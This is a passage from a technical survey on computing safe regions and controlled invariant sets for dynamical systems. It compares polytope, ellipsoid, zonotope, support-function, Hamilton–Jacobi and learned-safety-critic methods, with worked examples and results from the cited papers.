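Another way to limit the computation is to fix the complexity of the set in advance. An ellipsoid {x : xᵀQx ≤ 1} is invariant under a linear controller u = Kx if the matrix Q − (A + BK)ᵀQ(A + BK) has no negative eigenvalues. The unknowns Q and K multiply each other in this condition, but replacing them with P = Q⁻¹ and Y = KP turns it into the condition that a matrix linear in P and Y has no negative eigenvalues. A semidefinite program can then find, for example, a large ellipsoid that respects the limits on state and input.

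Polytopes usually fit the constraints better. In *Full-complexity Polytopic Robust Control Invariant Sets for Uncertain Linear Discrete Time Systems*, Liu, Tahir and Jaimoukha look for a polytope −b ≤ Px ≤ b with a chosen number of faces, together with a linear controller. The exact conditions are not convex, so they first compute an invariant polytope from a stricter convex condition and then enlarge it through a series of semidefinite programs. Each program keeps the set invariant, so a user can stop after any of them. The programs maximise the volume of an ellipsoid inside the polytope as a substitute for the polytope's own volume.

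For a system with four state variables, computing the initial polytope took 0.78 seconds and 20 rounds of improvement took 8.56 seconds. The result was larger than the "maximal" set that a standard iterative method found in 1.12 seconds, so that set was presumably maximal only for a particular controller. In another test, where the matrices A and B were uncertain, choosing the controller and the polytope together gave a much larger set than an earlier method with a given controller.

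Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear control and symmetric sets make the method conservative. If the input in the running example can range only from −1 to 0.2, the safe region is [−0.2, 1]. A set symmetric about 0 can cover at most [−0.2, 0.2], a third of the safe region's length. They also do not settle how well the method works for large systems.

#### Fixing which faces meet

Newer work requires neither a symmetric set nor a linear controller. It fixes the directions of a polytope's faces in a matrix F and makes their offsets y variables in the program, so the set is {x : Fx ≤ y}. The search for an invariant set is generally not convex if the offsets are arbitrary. *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025) adds linear inequalities on y so that the same faces always meet at the same corners, which makes each corner a linear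 function of y.

A square with one corner cut off illustrates this. If the limits are x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ y, with y between 1 and 2, the cut has corners at (1, y − 1) and (y − 1, 1). Above y = 2, the cut misses the square, so these formulas no longer apply.

The program assigns an input to each corner and requires the next state to satisfy the set's inequalities. Checking the corners is enough because a controller can handle any other state by mixing the corner inputs. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses this condition to certify invariance under disturbances, and *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Periodic Operation* (2025) applies the same representation to systems that repeat a cycle. In the example with inputs from −1 to 0.2, the corners are y₁ and −y₂. Keeping them inside the set requires y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.2, so a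 linear program finds all of [−0.2, 1].

The user still has to choose the face directions and the pattern of corners, which is difficult. *On Universal Minkowski Classes of Polytopes* (2026) examines whether polytopes with a fixed pattern can approximate any convex set.

According to *On Universal Minkowski Classes of Polytopes*, several other set problems in control also become convex once the pattern is fixed. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) reviews many of these reformulations. The program needs an input for every corner, so the approach suits systems with few state variables better than the 40-variable problems of Fiacchini and Alamir.

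### Size, dimension and controller

Anevlavis and Tabuada compared three approaches on the truck with trailers from the previous section. They used loops of length 2 for the lifting method and allowed the recursion from outside 50 steps. Each cell gives the computing time and the volume of the set:

| State variables | Lifting | Ellipsoid | Recursion from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 s, 19.9 | 0.07 s, 1.01 | 1.05 s, 21.7 |
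| 5 | 4.34 s, 0.262 | 0.11 s, 0.068 | 4.5 s, 20.8 |
| 7 | 57.9 s, 0.00004 | 0.13 s, 0.001 | 363 s, not converged |
| 9 | 853 s, negligible | 0.17 s, negligible | over 7,200 s, not converged |

With three variables, lifting found 92% of the largest set's volume in less than a third of the time. With five, it found only 1.3% and was hardly faster than the recursion, which found the whole set. Volume exaggerates the loss in high dimensions, because shrinking a five-dimensional set to 42% of its width in every direction also leaves 1.3% of its volume. With seven variables, the ellipsoid was 25 times as large as the lifted set and took a fraction of a second to compute.

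No comparable test covers all the methods, but their reported properties differ clearly:

| Method | Size of the set | Dimension | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward expansion (Liu and Ozay) | approaches the largest set once it has grown in every direction | low, because every step needs a projection | any input that keeps the state in the set |
| Linear programs (Fiacchini and Alamir) | grows with the number of steps N | 40 variables tested | a linear program at each step |
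| Input plans without projection (Anevlavis and colleagues) | approaches the largest set if there is no disturbance and an equilibrium lies in the interior | limited by the optimisation problem the controller can solve | the safe input nearest to a proposed one |
| Semidefinite programs (Liu and colleagues) | limited by symmetry and linear control | 4 variables tested | u = Kx |
| Fixed pattern of corners | limited by the chosen faces | limited by the number of corners | a mixture of corner inputs |

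The linear controller u = Kx covers only part of the safe region but needs just one matrix multiplication per step, which a very simple processor can handle. The methods that represent their sets implicitly work in higher dimensions, but their controllers must solve an optimisation problem while the system is running.

For some systems with few variables, a program can recompute the safe region fast enough for use during operation. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* considers systems in which a larger state always leads to a larger next state, and constraints that a permitted state still satisfies when any of its variables is lowered. A car with a single wall ahead is an example, because moving it back or reducing its velocity never makes it less safe. The program can then store a region on a grid as one height per column and find each height by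 binary search, searching all columns in parallel. It computed invariant sets on three-dimensional grids with a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds, and with 10¹⁴ cells in under two minutes.

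## From reachable-set algorithms to the safe region

Girard, Le Guernic and Maler designed their 2006 algorithm to run forward, but a program can also use it to step backward. If A is invertible, the states that some input sends into a set Z are

Pre(Z) = A⁻¹(Z ⊕ (−BU)) = A⁻¹Z ⊕ (−A⁻¹BU).

The backward recursion is the forward recursion ΦΩ ⊕ U with A⁻¹ in place of Φ and −A⁻¹BU in place of the input set. N backward steps take no more computation than N forward steps.

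These steps ignore where the system goes in between, so to find the safe region, a program has to intersect each set with K before taking the next step.

### Why the sums no longer separate

If we write V for −BU, the first two sets of the backward recursion are

K(1) = K ∩ A⁻¹(K ⊕ V),

K(2) = K ∩ A⁻¹([K ∩ A⁻¹(K ⊕ V)] ⊕ V).

Without the intersections, the second line would expand to A⁻²K ⊕ A⁻²V ⊕ A⁻¹V. The program could then keep the image of K and the input terms apart, which is what made the 2006 algorithm fast. With the intersections, expanding the line requires moving the last V inside the square bracket, and that would need the rule

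(P ∩ Q) ⊕ V = (P ⊕ V) ∩ (Q ⊕ V).

The left side of this rule always lies inside the right side, but the right side can be larger. A point may be the sum of an element of P and one v in V, and also the sum of a different element of Q and a different v. For a controller, this means using one input to satisfy the constraint after one step and another input to satisfy it after two.

The error can occur even when K is convex. Suppose A turns the plane by 90° anticlockwise, the input shifts the second coordinate by at most 1, and K is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). From (1, 0), only zero input keeps the state in K, and it leads to (0, 1). Every input then leads to a state whose first coordinate is −1, which is outside K, so no input sequence keeps the state in K for both steps. The expanded formula still includes (1, 0), because one input sequence puts the state in K after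 one step and a different one puts it in K after two. The second sequence is −1 and then 1, which leads to (0, 0), outside K, and then to (0, 1).

The expanded formula is still useful for rejecting states. It amounts to running the 2006 algorithm backward from K for each number of steps and intersecting the results. A state missing from any of these sets is doomed, because every input sequence takes it out of K by that step. The states that remain may be doomed too. In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure when |x| exceeds 3. All the sets are intervals, so the shortcut is exact here and gives the familiar half-widths 2, 1.5 and 1.25.

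Intersections also do not always preserve the zonotope format. In the plane, the intersection of two zonotopes with the same centre is a zonotope, because every convex polygon that is symmetric about a point is one. In three dimensions, the slab |x₁ + x₂ + x₃| ≤ 2 has the same centre as the cube [−1, 1]³, but it cuts off two corners of the cube and leaves triangular faces. The intersection is therefore not a zonotope, because every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its own centre.

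The Minkowski difference causes the same problem because it is an intersection of shifted copies of a set. *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes* uses the fact that subtracting the segment [−g, g] from a set P gives (P + g) ∩ (P − g). Subtracting a zonotope means repeating this step for each of its generators.

Polytopes can represent every set in the recursion exactly, but according to *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014), converting them from corners to faces at every step is intractable in high dimensions.

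### Viability kernels from maximal reachable sets

*Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* (Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues, 2012) keeps the recursion but allows any program for maximal reachable sets to compute the backward step. The only requirement is that the program and the intersection method each return a subset of the exact set.

In continuous time, the state could leave K between two steps. To prevent this, Kaynama and colleagues first remove every state closer than Mρ to the boundary of K, where M is an upper bound on the state's speed and ρ is the longest time step. The state cannot travel farther than Mρ within a step. They prove that the result is always an inner approximation of the exact set and, apart from boundary effects, can come arbitrarily close to it as the steps get shorter.

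The sets cover a finite horizon, however, so they can still contain states from which a later safety violation is unavoidable. A 30-minute guarantee may be enough for a 30-minute operation. The guarantee extends beyond the horizon if a computed set lies inside the next one, because every state in the set then has an input that leads back into it, so the set is controlled invariant.

#### Ellipsoids

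Kaynama and colleagues tried the scheme with ellipsoids. At each step, their program computes an ellipsoid inside the backward reachable set that touches the set's boundary in one chosen direction. It intersects this ellipsoid with K, which is also an ellipsoid, then uses a semidefinite program to replace the intersection with the largest ellipsoid inside it. It repeats the whole computation for several directions and takes the union of the results.

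Every replacement loses some states. For example, two concentric ellipses with half-axes 2 and 1, one horizontal and one vertical, have an intersection of area 3.71. The largest ellipse inside it is the unit disc, with an area of 3.14, so a single replacement loses 15% of the area. The next step starts from this smaller set, so errors accumulate as in the wrapping effect, except that they shrink the set instead of enlarging it.

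Kaynama and colleagues found that shorter time steps improved the result in their test, even though they require more replacements. For a double integrator with a horizon of one second, increasing the number of steps from 13 to 377 reduced the states that the method missed from 8.7% to 2.4% of the points on a test grid. They explain that the set changes less in each short step, so each replacement loses less. Shorter steps also mean that K has to shrink less at the start, in this test by 0.002 instead of 0.058.

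For a Boeing 747 model with four state variables, the method took about 10 minutes to find states from which the aircraft can stay within its flight limits for two seconds. A grid method took 5.4 hours with 45 points per dimension, about 4 million in total. With the same number of points per dimension, a grid for seven variables would have over 370 billion points. Kaynama and colleagues analyzed a seven-variable model of a patient's response to a muscle-relaxing drug during a 30-minute operation in 986 seconds. Only 15 of the 30 random directions they tried produced a nonempty set.

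#### Support functions

The support function of an intersection has no closed formula, but one can compute it by minimisation:

ρ_P∩Q(ℓ) = the smallest value of ρ_P(ℓ − w) + ρ_Q(w) over all vectors w.

The vector w splits the direction ℓ into a part for P and a part for Q. Let P be the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 4 and Q the box |x₁| ≤ 4, |x₂| ≤ 1. Each box has support 5 in the direction (1, 1). Splitting this direction into (1, 0) for P and (0, 1) for Q gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is the exact support of their intersection.

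In *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues build a second algorithm on this rule. Applying the rule naively at every step would make the number of support evaluations grow exponentially, so they write the support of K(n) as a single convex minimisation over n vectors w₁, …, wₙ, one for each intersection.

For two steps of the running example, the support of K is 3|w| and that of V is |w|, and moving back one step halves w. The expression to minimise is

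3|1 − w₂| + 3|w₂/2 − w₁| + 3|w₁/2| + |w₁/2| + |w₂/2|.

The minimum is at w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 1/2, where the terms are 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. They add up to 1.5, the half-width of K(2).

The program still includes the intersections, but it never stores an intermediate set, so no step relies on an approximation of the previous one. The solution for each direction also gives a point on the boundary of K(n). The convex hull of these points is an inner approximation, and the supports give an outer one. If the solver stops slightly short of the minimum, the outer approximation remains valid because every choice of the vectors gives an upper bound. But the inner approximation is no longer guaranteed to lie within K(n), since a computed boundary point may be just outside it.

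Maidens and colleagues compared three representations on a double integrator with a time step of 0.1 seconds:

| Representation | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | 1.65 s | exact |
| Ellipsoids | 105 s for 5 directions, 280 s for 20 | too small, and more directions help only to a limited extent |
| Support functions | 28 s for 5 directions, 56 s for 20 | as accurate as desired with enough directions |

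The constraint sets differed slightly, with a square for the polytopes and a disc for the others. Polytopes are the best choice in two dimensions, but Maidens and colleagues found them infeasible in more than four dimensions.

They used support functions to analyse a model of the anaesthetic propofol in an 11-year-old child during a 90-minute operation. The model has six variables and 360 time steps, so each of the 18 directions required a minimisation over 2,160 unknowns. The whole computation took 693 seconds. The result shows that if too little of the drug has accumulated in the slowly absorbing tissues, the permitted infusion rate cannot keep the concentrations within their limits, so the patient needs a large first dose. For a model of a heated rod with 20 variables and 20 time steps, the computation took 425 seconds for 120 directions.

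*Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets, 2019) uses zonotopes for the same purpose. It finds inner approximations by scaling zonotopes with convex optimisation and demonstrates the method on a six-variable quadrotor model.

#### Splitting the system

Another response is to divide a large system into small ones that a grid method can handle. In *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, Kaynama and Oishi (2013) prove that this decomposition is exact if the parts do not influence each other and have separate inputs and constraints.

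A shared input can cause unsafe states to be labeled safe. In their counterexample, ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = x₂ − u, with |u| ≤ 1 and both variables between −1 and 1. Each variable alone can stay in its range from any starting point, so combining the two results labels the whole square safe. But at (1, 1), the first variable needs u = −1 to stay in range and the second needs u = 1. The input cancels out of the sum x₁ + x₂, which grows exponentially in magnitude unless it is zero, so the true safe region is only the diagonal x₂ = −x₁.

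### Zonotopes when there is a disturbance

With a disturbance w from a set W, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew, the backward step becomes

Xₖ₊₁ = A⁻¹((Xₖ ⊖ EW) ⊕ (−BU)).

The set Xₖ contains the states that a controller can steer into a target in exactly k steps for every possible disturbance. Yang and Ozay (2021) point out in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* that reversing time in a forward algorithm does not give this set. A forward computation allows all values of every uncertain quantity, whereas each backward step requires a control input that works for every disturbance. The Minkowski difference accounts for the disturbance in that step.

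Yang and Ozay replace that difference with a linear program. Suppose Xₖ is a zonotope with generators g₁, …, g_N. They look for a second zonotope that contains EW and has generators α₁g₁, …, α_N g_N, with every αᵢ between 0 and 1. The difference between the two zonotopes is exact and easy to compute, because its generators are (1 − α₁)g₁, …, (1 − α_N)g_N. Since the second zonotope contains EW, the result is an inner approximation of the original difference.

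The linear program expresses each corner of EW as a combination of the generators and minimises a weighted sum of the αᵢ. For the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a disturbance of up to 0.2 in each coordinate and equal weights, the solution is α = (0.2, 0.2, 0). The remaining generators (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (1, 1) give the exact difference. In three or more dimensions, the exact difference may not be a zonotope, so some loss may be unavoidable.

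The program lists the corners of W, so it becomes large when W has many dimensions. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners. Yang and Ozay use earlier work by Sadraddini and Tedrake to derive an alternative that doesn't list the corners, but its size grows with the square of the number of generators. In about 2,000 random tests, the two methods produced sets of similar size.

Each step still adds as many generators as the input set has. To reduce their number while staying inside the true set, Yang and Ozay replace two generators gᵢ and gⱼ with their sum or difference. This would collapse a square to one of its diagonals, but merging a well-chosen pair hardly changed the volume of zonotopes with more than three times as many generators as dimensions.

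They tested the method on two aircraft models with six variables each. The computation got stuck at the third backward step, both with exact polytope operations and with an existing approximation of the difference. The new method continued well past the 39th step. In a system with ten variables, four of which oscillated and could not be influenced by the controller, the new method computed 50 steps, and the resulting controller reached a small target box under random disturbances.

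#### Adding the intersection

These zonotopes do not account for K at intermediate times. Constrained zonotopes can, because intersecting one with a half-space adds only one generator and one equation to its description. *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) notes that intersections are easy with constrained zonotopes, but the Minkowski difference, which the backward step also needs, is hard.

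*Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) approximates this difference with closed-form formulas based on least squares, so the method needs no optimisation solver. It computed an inner approximation for 20 steps of a system with 100 variables in under 15 seconds, whereas the polytope recursion for the largest controlled invariant set had difficulty with seven variables.

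If the target is K itself, such a set guarantees safety for only 20 steps. If the target is a controlled invariant set inside K, and the program intersects the computed set with K at every step, the computation is the inside-out algorithm of the previous section with a more scalable representation.

### The doomed states of a convex obstacle

A program can also compute the doomed states and remove them from K. A state x must enter the failure set G at the next step if Ax + Bu lies in G for every input u. This means that Ax lies in G ⊖ BU, so the one-step doomed set is

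A⁻¹(G ⊖ BU).

If the obstacle G is convex, this set is also convex. When G is a polytope, the program only has to lower the bound of each face by the support of BU in the direction of that face's normal. If G is too thin for the range of possible inputs, the difference is empty, and no state is certain to hit the obstacle in one step.

Suppose a vehicle moves forward by 1 to 3 metres per step, so that x⁺ = x + u with u between 1 and 3, and a pit covers the positions from 0 to 3. The one-step doomed set is [−1, 0]. After exactly two steps the vehicle has moved between 2 and 6 metres. That range is wider than the pit, so no starting position guarantees that the vehicle is in the pit then.

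But a vehicle at −2 is doomed. Its next position is between −1 and 1, so it will be either in the pit or in the one-step doomed set. The same argument works for −3, −4 and so on, because the vehicle cannot jump over the pit. Every position to the left is therefore doomed, but the sets for fixed times contain only the last metre, because the moment of failure from the other positions depends on the inputs.

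The correct recursion adds the new doomed states to G before the next step:

D(k+1) = G ∪ A⁻¹(D(k) ⊖ BU), starting from D(0) = G.

In the example, this gives [−1, 3], [−2, 3], [−3, 3] and so on, but the program must subtract BU from the whole union. If it treats the pieces [−1, 0] and [0, 3] separately, it gets only [−1, 0] again, because the first piece is too short. In higher dimensions the union is usually not convex, so the format that made the first step easy no longer works.

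This is the earlier obstruction restated in terms of complements. The complement of a union is an intersection, and the states outside every fixed-time set are exactly those in the set given by the expanded formula for K(k).

### Backward sets in continuous time

Wetzlinger and Althoff compute both doomed and steerable states for ẋ = Ax + Bu + Ew with a method that avoids the step-by-step recursion. Let Z_U(t) be the set of displacements that the control inputs alone can cause by time t, and Z_W(t) the corresponding set for the disturbance. A program can accumulate both in the same way as the sum S in the 2006 algorithm, without a wrapping effect. For an obstacle G and a goal T, the backward sets at time t are then

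minimal: e^(−At)((G ⊕ (−Z_W(t))) ⊖ Z_U(t)),

maximal: e^(−At)((T ⊖ Z_W(t)) ⊕ (−Z_U(t))).

A state x belongs to the minimal set if for every z_u in Z_U(t) there is some z_w in Z_W(t) such that e^(At)x + z_u + z_w lies in G. In the proof, "there is" becomes a Minkowski sum and "for every" becomes a Minkowski difference. For the maximal set, the controller and the disturbance swap roles.

These definitions require the controller to fix its inputs in advance, so when the target set is a goal, the maximal set is smaller than necessary but still valid.

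#### A fixed time

For an obstacle with faces h·x ≤ d, the program raises each bound d by the support of −Z_W(t) in direction h, lowers it by the support of Z_U(t), and applies e^(−At) to the result. It overestimates Z_W and underestimates Z_U so that any error makes the set larger, not smaller. Even if both are exact, raising the bounds can make the set too large, because the true sum of the obstacle and −Z_W(t) may have faces in directions that G does not include. Adding directions to G reduces this error.

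Consider a car with acceleration limited to 1 m/s² and an obstacle covering the positions from 0 to 4 metres. By time t, the input can change the position by up to t²/2. The car is therefore certain to be inside the obstacle at time t if

t²/2 ≤ q + tv ≤ 4 − t²/2.

After two seconds, no state satisfies this condition any more. Yet a car 12 metres before the obstacle and moving towards it at 5 m/s cannot avoid hitting it, because it needs 12.5 metres to stop.

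#### A whole period

The minimal backward tube includes such states. To approximate it from outside, Wetzlinger and Althoff intersect the backward tubes for a selection of input signals, which they choose as follows:

1. They fix the input at the centre of its range and compute the backward tube as a sequence of constrained zonotopes, each enlarged to cover the times between two steps.
2. For each of the 2n axis directions, they pick the input signal that keeps the tube as short as possible in that direction, and compute only its support there.
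3. These supports form a box, and they intersect every constrained zonotope with it.

Suppose a vehicle moves continuously at a speed between 1 and 3, the pit runs from 0 to 3, and the horizon is T seconds. The tube for the central speed of 2 reaches back to −2T, and the tube for the slowest speed reaches back to −T. Their intersection is [−T, 3], which is exact.

For the maximal tube, the program needs an inner approximation. It shrinks the goal to allow for curved trajectories between two steps, computes a set for each short interval and takes the union. This union can miss states too, because if the disturbance is large, a trajectory may be certain to pass through the goal without being certain to be there at any particular moment.

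The running times grow only polynomially with the number n of state variables, provided that the number of time steps is fixed and the descriptions of the sets grow in proportion to n:

| Set | Approximation | Computation | Does the error vanish with the time step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, fixed time | outer | n³ | only without a disturbance |
| Minimal tube | outer | n^4.5 | no |
| Maximal, fixed time | inner | n^4.5 | yes |
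| Maximal tube | inner | n^4.5 | only without a disturbance |

Doubling n multiplies n³ by 8 and n^4.5 by about 23. On a grid with 35 points per dimension, each additional variable multiplies the number of points by 35.

#### Results

Wetzlinger and Althoff compared their method with a grid-based Hamilton–Jacobi solver on a pursuit game with four state variables. Computing their minimal tube took 0.11 seconds, while the solver took 2.4 seconds with 15 grid points per dimension and 197 seconds with 35. The resulting sets were similar. In a second test, with a six-variable quadrotor model close to the ground, a wider range of thrust shrank the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, as expected.

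The largest test was a platoon of trucks with three state variables each. The leading truck's acceleration is the disturbance, the horizon is two seconds, and a dash means that the computation exceeded the limit of 100 seconds:

| State variables | Minimal, fixed time | Minimal tube | Maximal, fixed time | Maximal tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.01 s | 2.2 s | 0.06 s | 0.22 s |
| 51 | 0.01 s | 7.8 s | 0.09 s | 0.26 s |
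| 99 | 0.03 s | 70 s | 0.43 s | 2.2 s |
| 150 | 0.07 s | – | 0.68 s | 5.2 s |
| 300 | 0.42 s | – | 2.7 s | 22 s |
| 999 | 11 s | – | 45 s | – |
| 2,001 | 84 s | – | – | – |

The fastest column, with 2,001 variables, is for the fixed-time minimal set, which can miss states from which failure is unavoidable. Determining safety requires the minimal tube, whose computation reached 99 variables within the limit, still far more than the four or so that grids can handle.

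Removing the computed tube from K does not give the safe region, because the tube covers only two seconds. The method also handles only one convex obstacle at a time, but when K is a box, the failure set surrounds it. A car may be able to avoid each of two obstacles only by steering into the other. If the tubes are computed separately, neither contains the car's state, so removing both from K would still leave that state in.

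The maximal tube can provide a guarantee without a time limit if a controller can keep the system in the goal set forever. Using a quadrotor model with 12 variables, Wetzlinger and Althoff took 6.3 seconds to compute states from which the quadrotor can reach such a set within one second despite the disturbance. They mention a stricter definition, supported by Hamilton–Jacobi and sum-of-squares methods, that also requires the trajectory to respect state constraints on the way. Their own algorithms omit this requirement, so the quadrotor could pass through a forbidden state before it reaches the safe set.

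## Learned safety critics compared with computed safe regions

The methods described so far require known matrices A and B, and most also require convex sets. An inner approximation computed this way contains only states that are proven safe. A safety critic is a learned function that predicts whether failure can still be avoided after taking a given action in a given state. It is learned from sampled transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the next state and some signal about failure, so it needs neither a formula for the dynamics nor convexity.

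A critic usually has to be trained on some failures before it can predict them. In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure when |x| exceeds 3, a system that starts at 1.3 moves to 1.6 and then 2.2 even under the strongest push toward zero. Failure was unavoidable from the start, but the data don't show this until the third step, when x reaches 3.4. Such an episode uses a little computing time in a simulator, but it may break a physical robot.

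### Hamilton–Jacobi methods

For nonlinear systems with few state variables, researchers usually compare learned regions with the output of a Hamilton–Jacobi solver. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give an overview of this analysis, which engineers had by then applied to many small systems. The user supplies the dynamics ẋ = f(x,u) and a margin g(x), such as the signed distance to the failure set. The value function

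V(x,t) = sup over inputs of min over s in [t,T] of g(x(s))

gives the smallest margin between time t and the horizon T under the best control. If it is positive, a controller can avoid failure until T. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, write the equation for V as

0 = min{g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V·f(x,u)}, with V(x,T) = g(x).

At every point, one of the two terms is zero, so either the current margin is the smallest along the best trajectory or the value stays constant along that trajectory. For a linear system with one input and |u| ≤ ū, the maximum is ∇V·Ax + ū|∇V·B|, so the best input is always at one of its limits.

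A solver stores V on a grid and steps backward from T. In discrete time, the running example starts with V = 3 − |x|. One step back, V = 4 − 2|x| where |x| is at least 1, so V is zero at |x| = 2. After another step, the zero is at |x| = 1.5. The backward recursion gives the same bounds, but V also gives the remaining margin.

Grids are practical only for small systems. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables, and *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about six.

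A grid solution is also approximate. According to Tabbara and colleagues, ordinary solvers become exact only as the grid spacing goes to zero, and at any finite spacing the computed region may be too large or too small. Their method avoids this by following whole cells. It moves the centre of a cell forward and surrounds the result with a ball, whose radius is the cell's half-width times a bound on how fast the dynamics can spread neighbouring states apart. In the running example that bound is 2, so the radius for the cell [0.9, 1] is 0.1. The input −1 moves the cell's centre from 0.95 to 0.9, and the ball is [0.8, 1]. A lower bound on V that accounts for every state in the ball is valid for every state in the cell. Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to five variables.

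### What a discount factor does to the boundary

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this value function to reinforcement learning. Without a time limit, the discrete-time value satisfies

V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

Like the binary equation, this one does not define a contraction. Adding a time limit does not help, because the update then changes with the time remaining, as *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) notes in its discussion of finite horizons. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discount factor γ below 1:

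V_γ(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a of V_γ(s′)}.

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends immediately and the score is the current margin. Repeated substitution now converges to a single solution.

That solution is never below the undiscounted value. To prove this, let T_γ be the operation on the right-hand side and apply it to V. The minimum inside it is then V(s) itself, so

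T_γV(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γV(s).

V is defined as a minimum that includes g(s), so V ≤ g and therefore T_γV ≥ V. Since T_γ preserves order, applying it repeatedly to V gives a nondecreasing sequence of functions. This sequence converges to V_γ because T_γ is a contraction, so V_γ ≥ V everywhere.

The set of states with V_γ ≥ 0 therefore contains every safe state, but it may also contain states from which failure is unavoidable, so membership in the set does not prove that a state is safe.

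#### A doomed state with a positive value

Take the margin 3 − |x| in the running example, set γ = 0.9 and end each episode at failure, where the value equals the margin. The table follows the system from 1.3 when the controller always pushes toward zero with full force:

| Step | State | Margin | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.28 |
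| 3 | 3.4 | −0.4 | −0.40 |

We fill in the last column from the bottom. At 2.2, for example, the value is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.28. At 1.3 the value is positive, although every input sequence from there leads to failure within three steps.

Choosing actions to maximise the value can only raise it. With the three actions −1, 0 and 1, the value at 1.3 is 0.13. At 1.6, the action with the highest score is 0, which immediately ends the episode in the state 3.2 with a margin of −0.2. Action −1, which pushes the state toward zero, would delay the failure by a step, but the episode would end with a margin of −0.4. The critic therefore gives a shallow immediate failure a higher score than a deeper, later one.

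With γ = 0.95, the value at 1.3 becomes negative. But for any γ below 1, some states from which failure is unavoidable still have a positive value, because a system that starts close enough to 1 takes so long to fail that the failure barely affects the value.

A user can require the value to exceed some positive threshold η instead of 0. In this example, the value at x = 1 is 2, and the values of doomed states just above 1 come arbitrarily close to 2, so any threshold below 2 admits doomed states. The threshold 2 excludes them all, but it is the margin at the edge of the safe region, so choosing it requires already knowing where that edge is. Castellano and colleagues likewise see no straightforward link between γ and the threshold needed for safety.

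Raising γ also slows the computation. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds of substitution reduce any initial error by a factor of 100, but with γ = 0.9999 this takes about 46,000 rounds.

The earlier formulation in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, also has a unique solution. According to Solanki and colleagues, it is based on a score for whole trajectories, unlike the equation of Fisac and colleagues. But its safe set can also be too large or too small at any fixed discount, because late failures count for less.

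#### Critics that estimate risk

Like the binary critic, risk-based critics use only a failure signal, but they estimate its expected discounted sum. If failure ends the episode and is certain after n steps, the sum is γⁿ. With γ = 0.9 and the best control, this gives 0.73 at x = 1.3 and 0.31 at x = 1.001, where failure takes eleven steps. A value of 0.31 could also result from a 35% chance of failing at the next step and no risk afterwards.

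In this example, safe states have a risk of exactly 0, while doomed states near 1 have risks arbitrarily close to 0. A learned function always has some error, so in practice the user must allow a small positive risk, and any positive limit admits some doomed states.

#### Discounting toward a goal

The direction of the error reverses if the task is to reach a target set without failing on the way. An episode that ends before the system reaches the target then counts as unsuccessful, so discounting lowers the score of slow successes. Hsu and colleagues, who introduced this version, prove that the resulting region lies inside the true one for every γ. The region approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

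Suppose the target in the running example is the controlled invariant set [−0.5, 0.5]. With γ = 0.9 and the full input interval, the discounted equation gives a region that contains 0.99 but not 0.995. Since 0.995 is also safe, this region is slightly too small. With the same γ, the version without a target gives a region that contains 1.3.

A learner can use an invariant set computed from a linear model near an equilibrium as its target, provided that the computation accounts for the model's error.

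### The pendulum experiment of 2024

Castellano and colleagues tested their binary critic on an inverted pendulum in 2024. The state is the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. Failure means falling to the horizontal, |θ| ≥ π/2, and the controller chooses among five equally spaced torques.

Their algorithm trains a neural network to classify state-action pairs. It starts with a small grid of pairs near the upright position that it takes to be safe. Without this seed, training could end at the useless solution that labels everything unsafe. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

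1. It runs ten episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently labels safe.
2. It computes a label for each recorded transition from the right-hand side of the binary Bellman equation and keeps those labelled unsafe.
3. It trains the network until it classifies all of these pairs and the seed correctly.
4. It recomputes the labels with the new network and trains again if any of them no longer match.

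The experiments compared the binary critic with the discounted critic of Fisac and colleagues, using γ = 0.9999 and several thresholds. Each method ran with five random seeds. The binary critic caused significantly fewer failures during training, and its trained policy was safe in all or almost all test episodes. The discounted critic achieved a perfect safety rate only with high thresholds.

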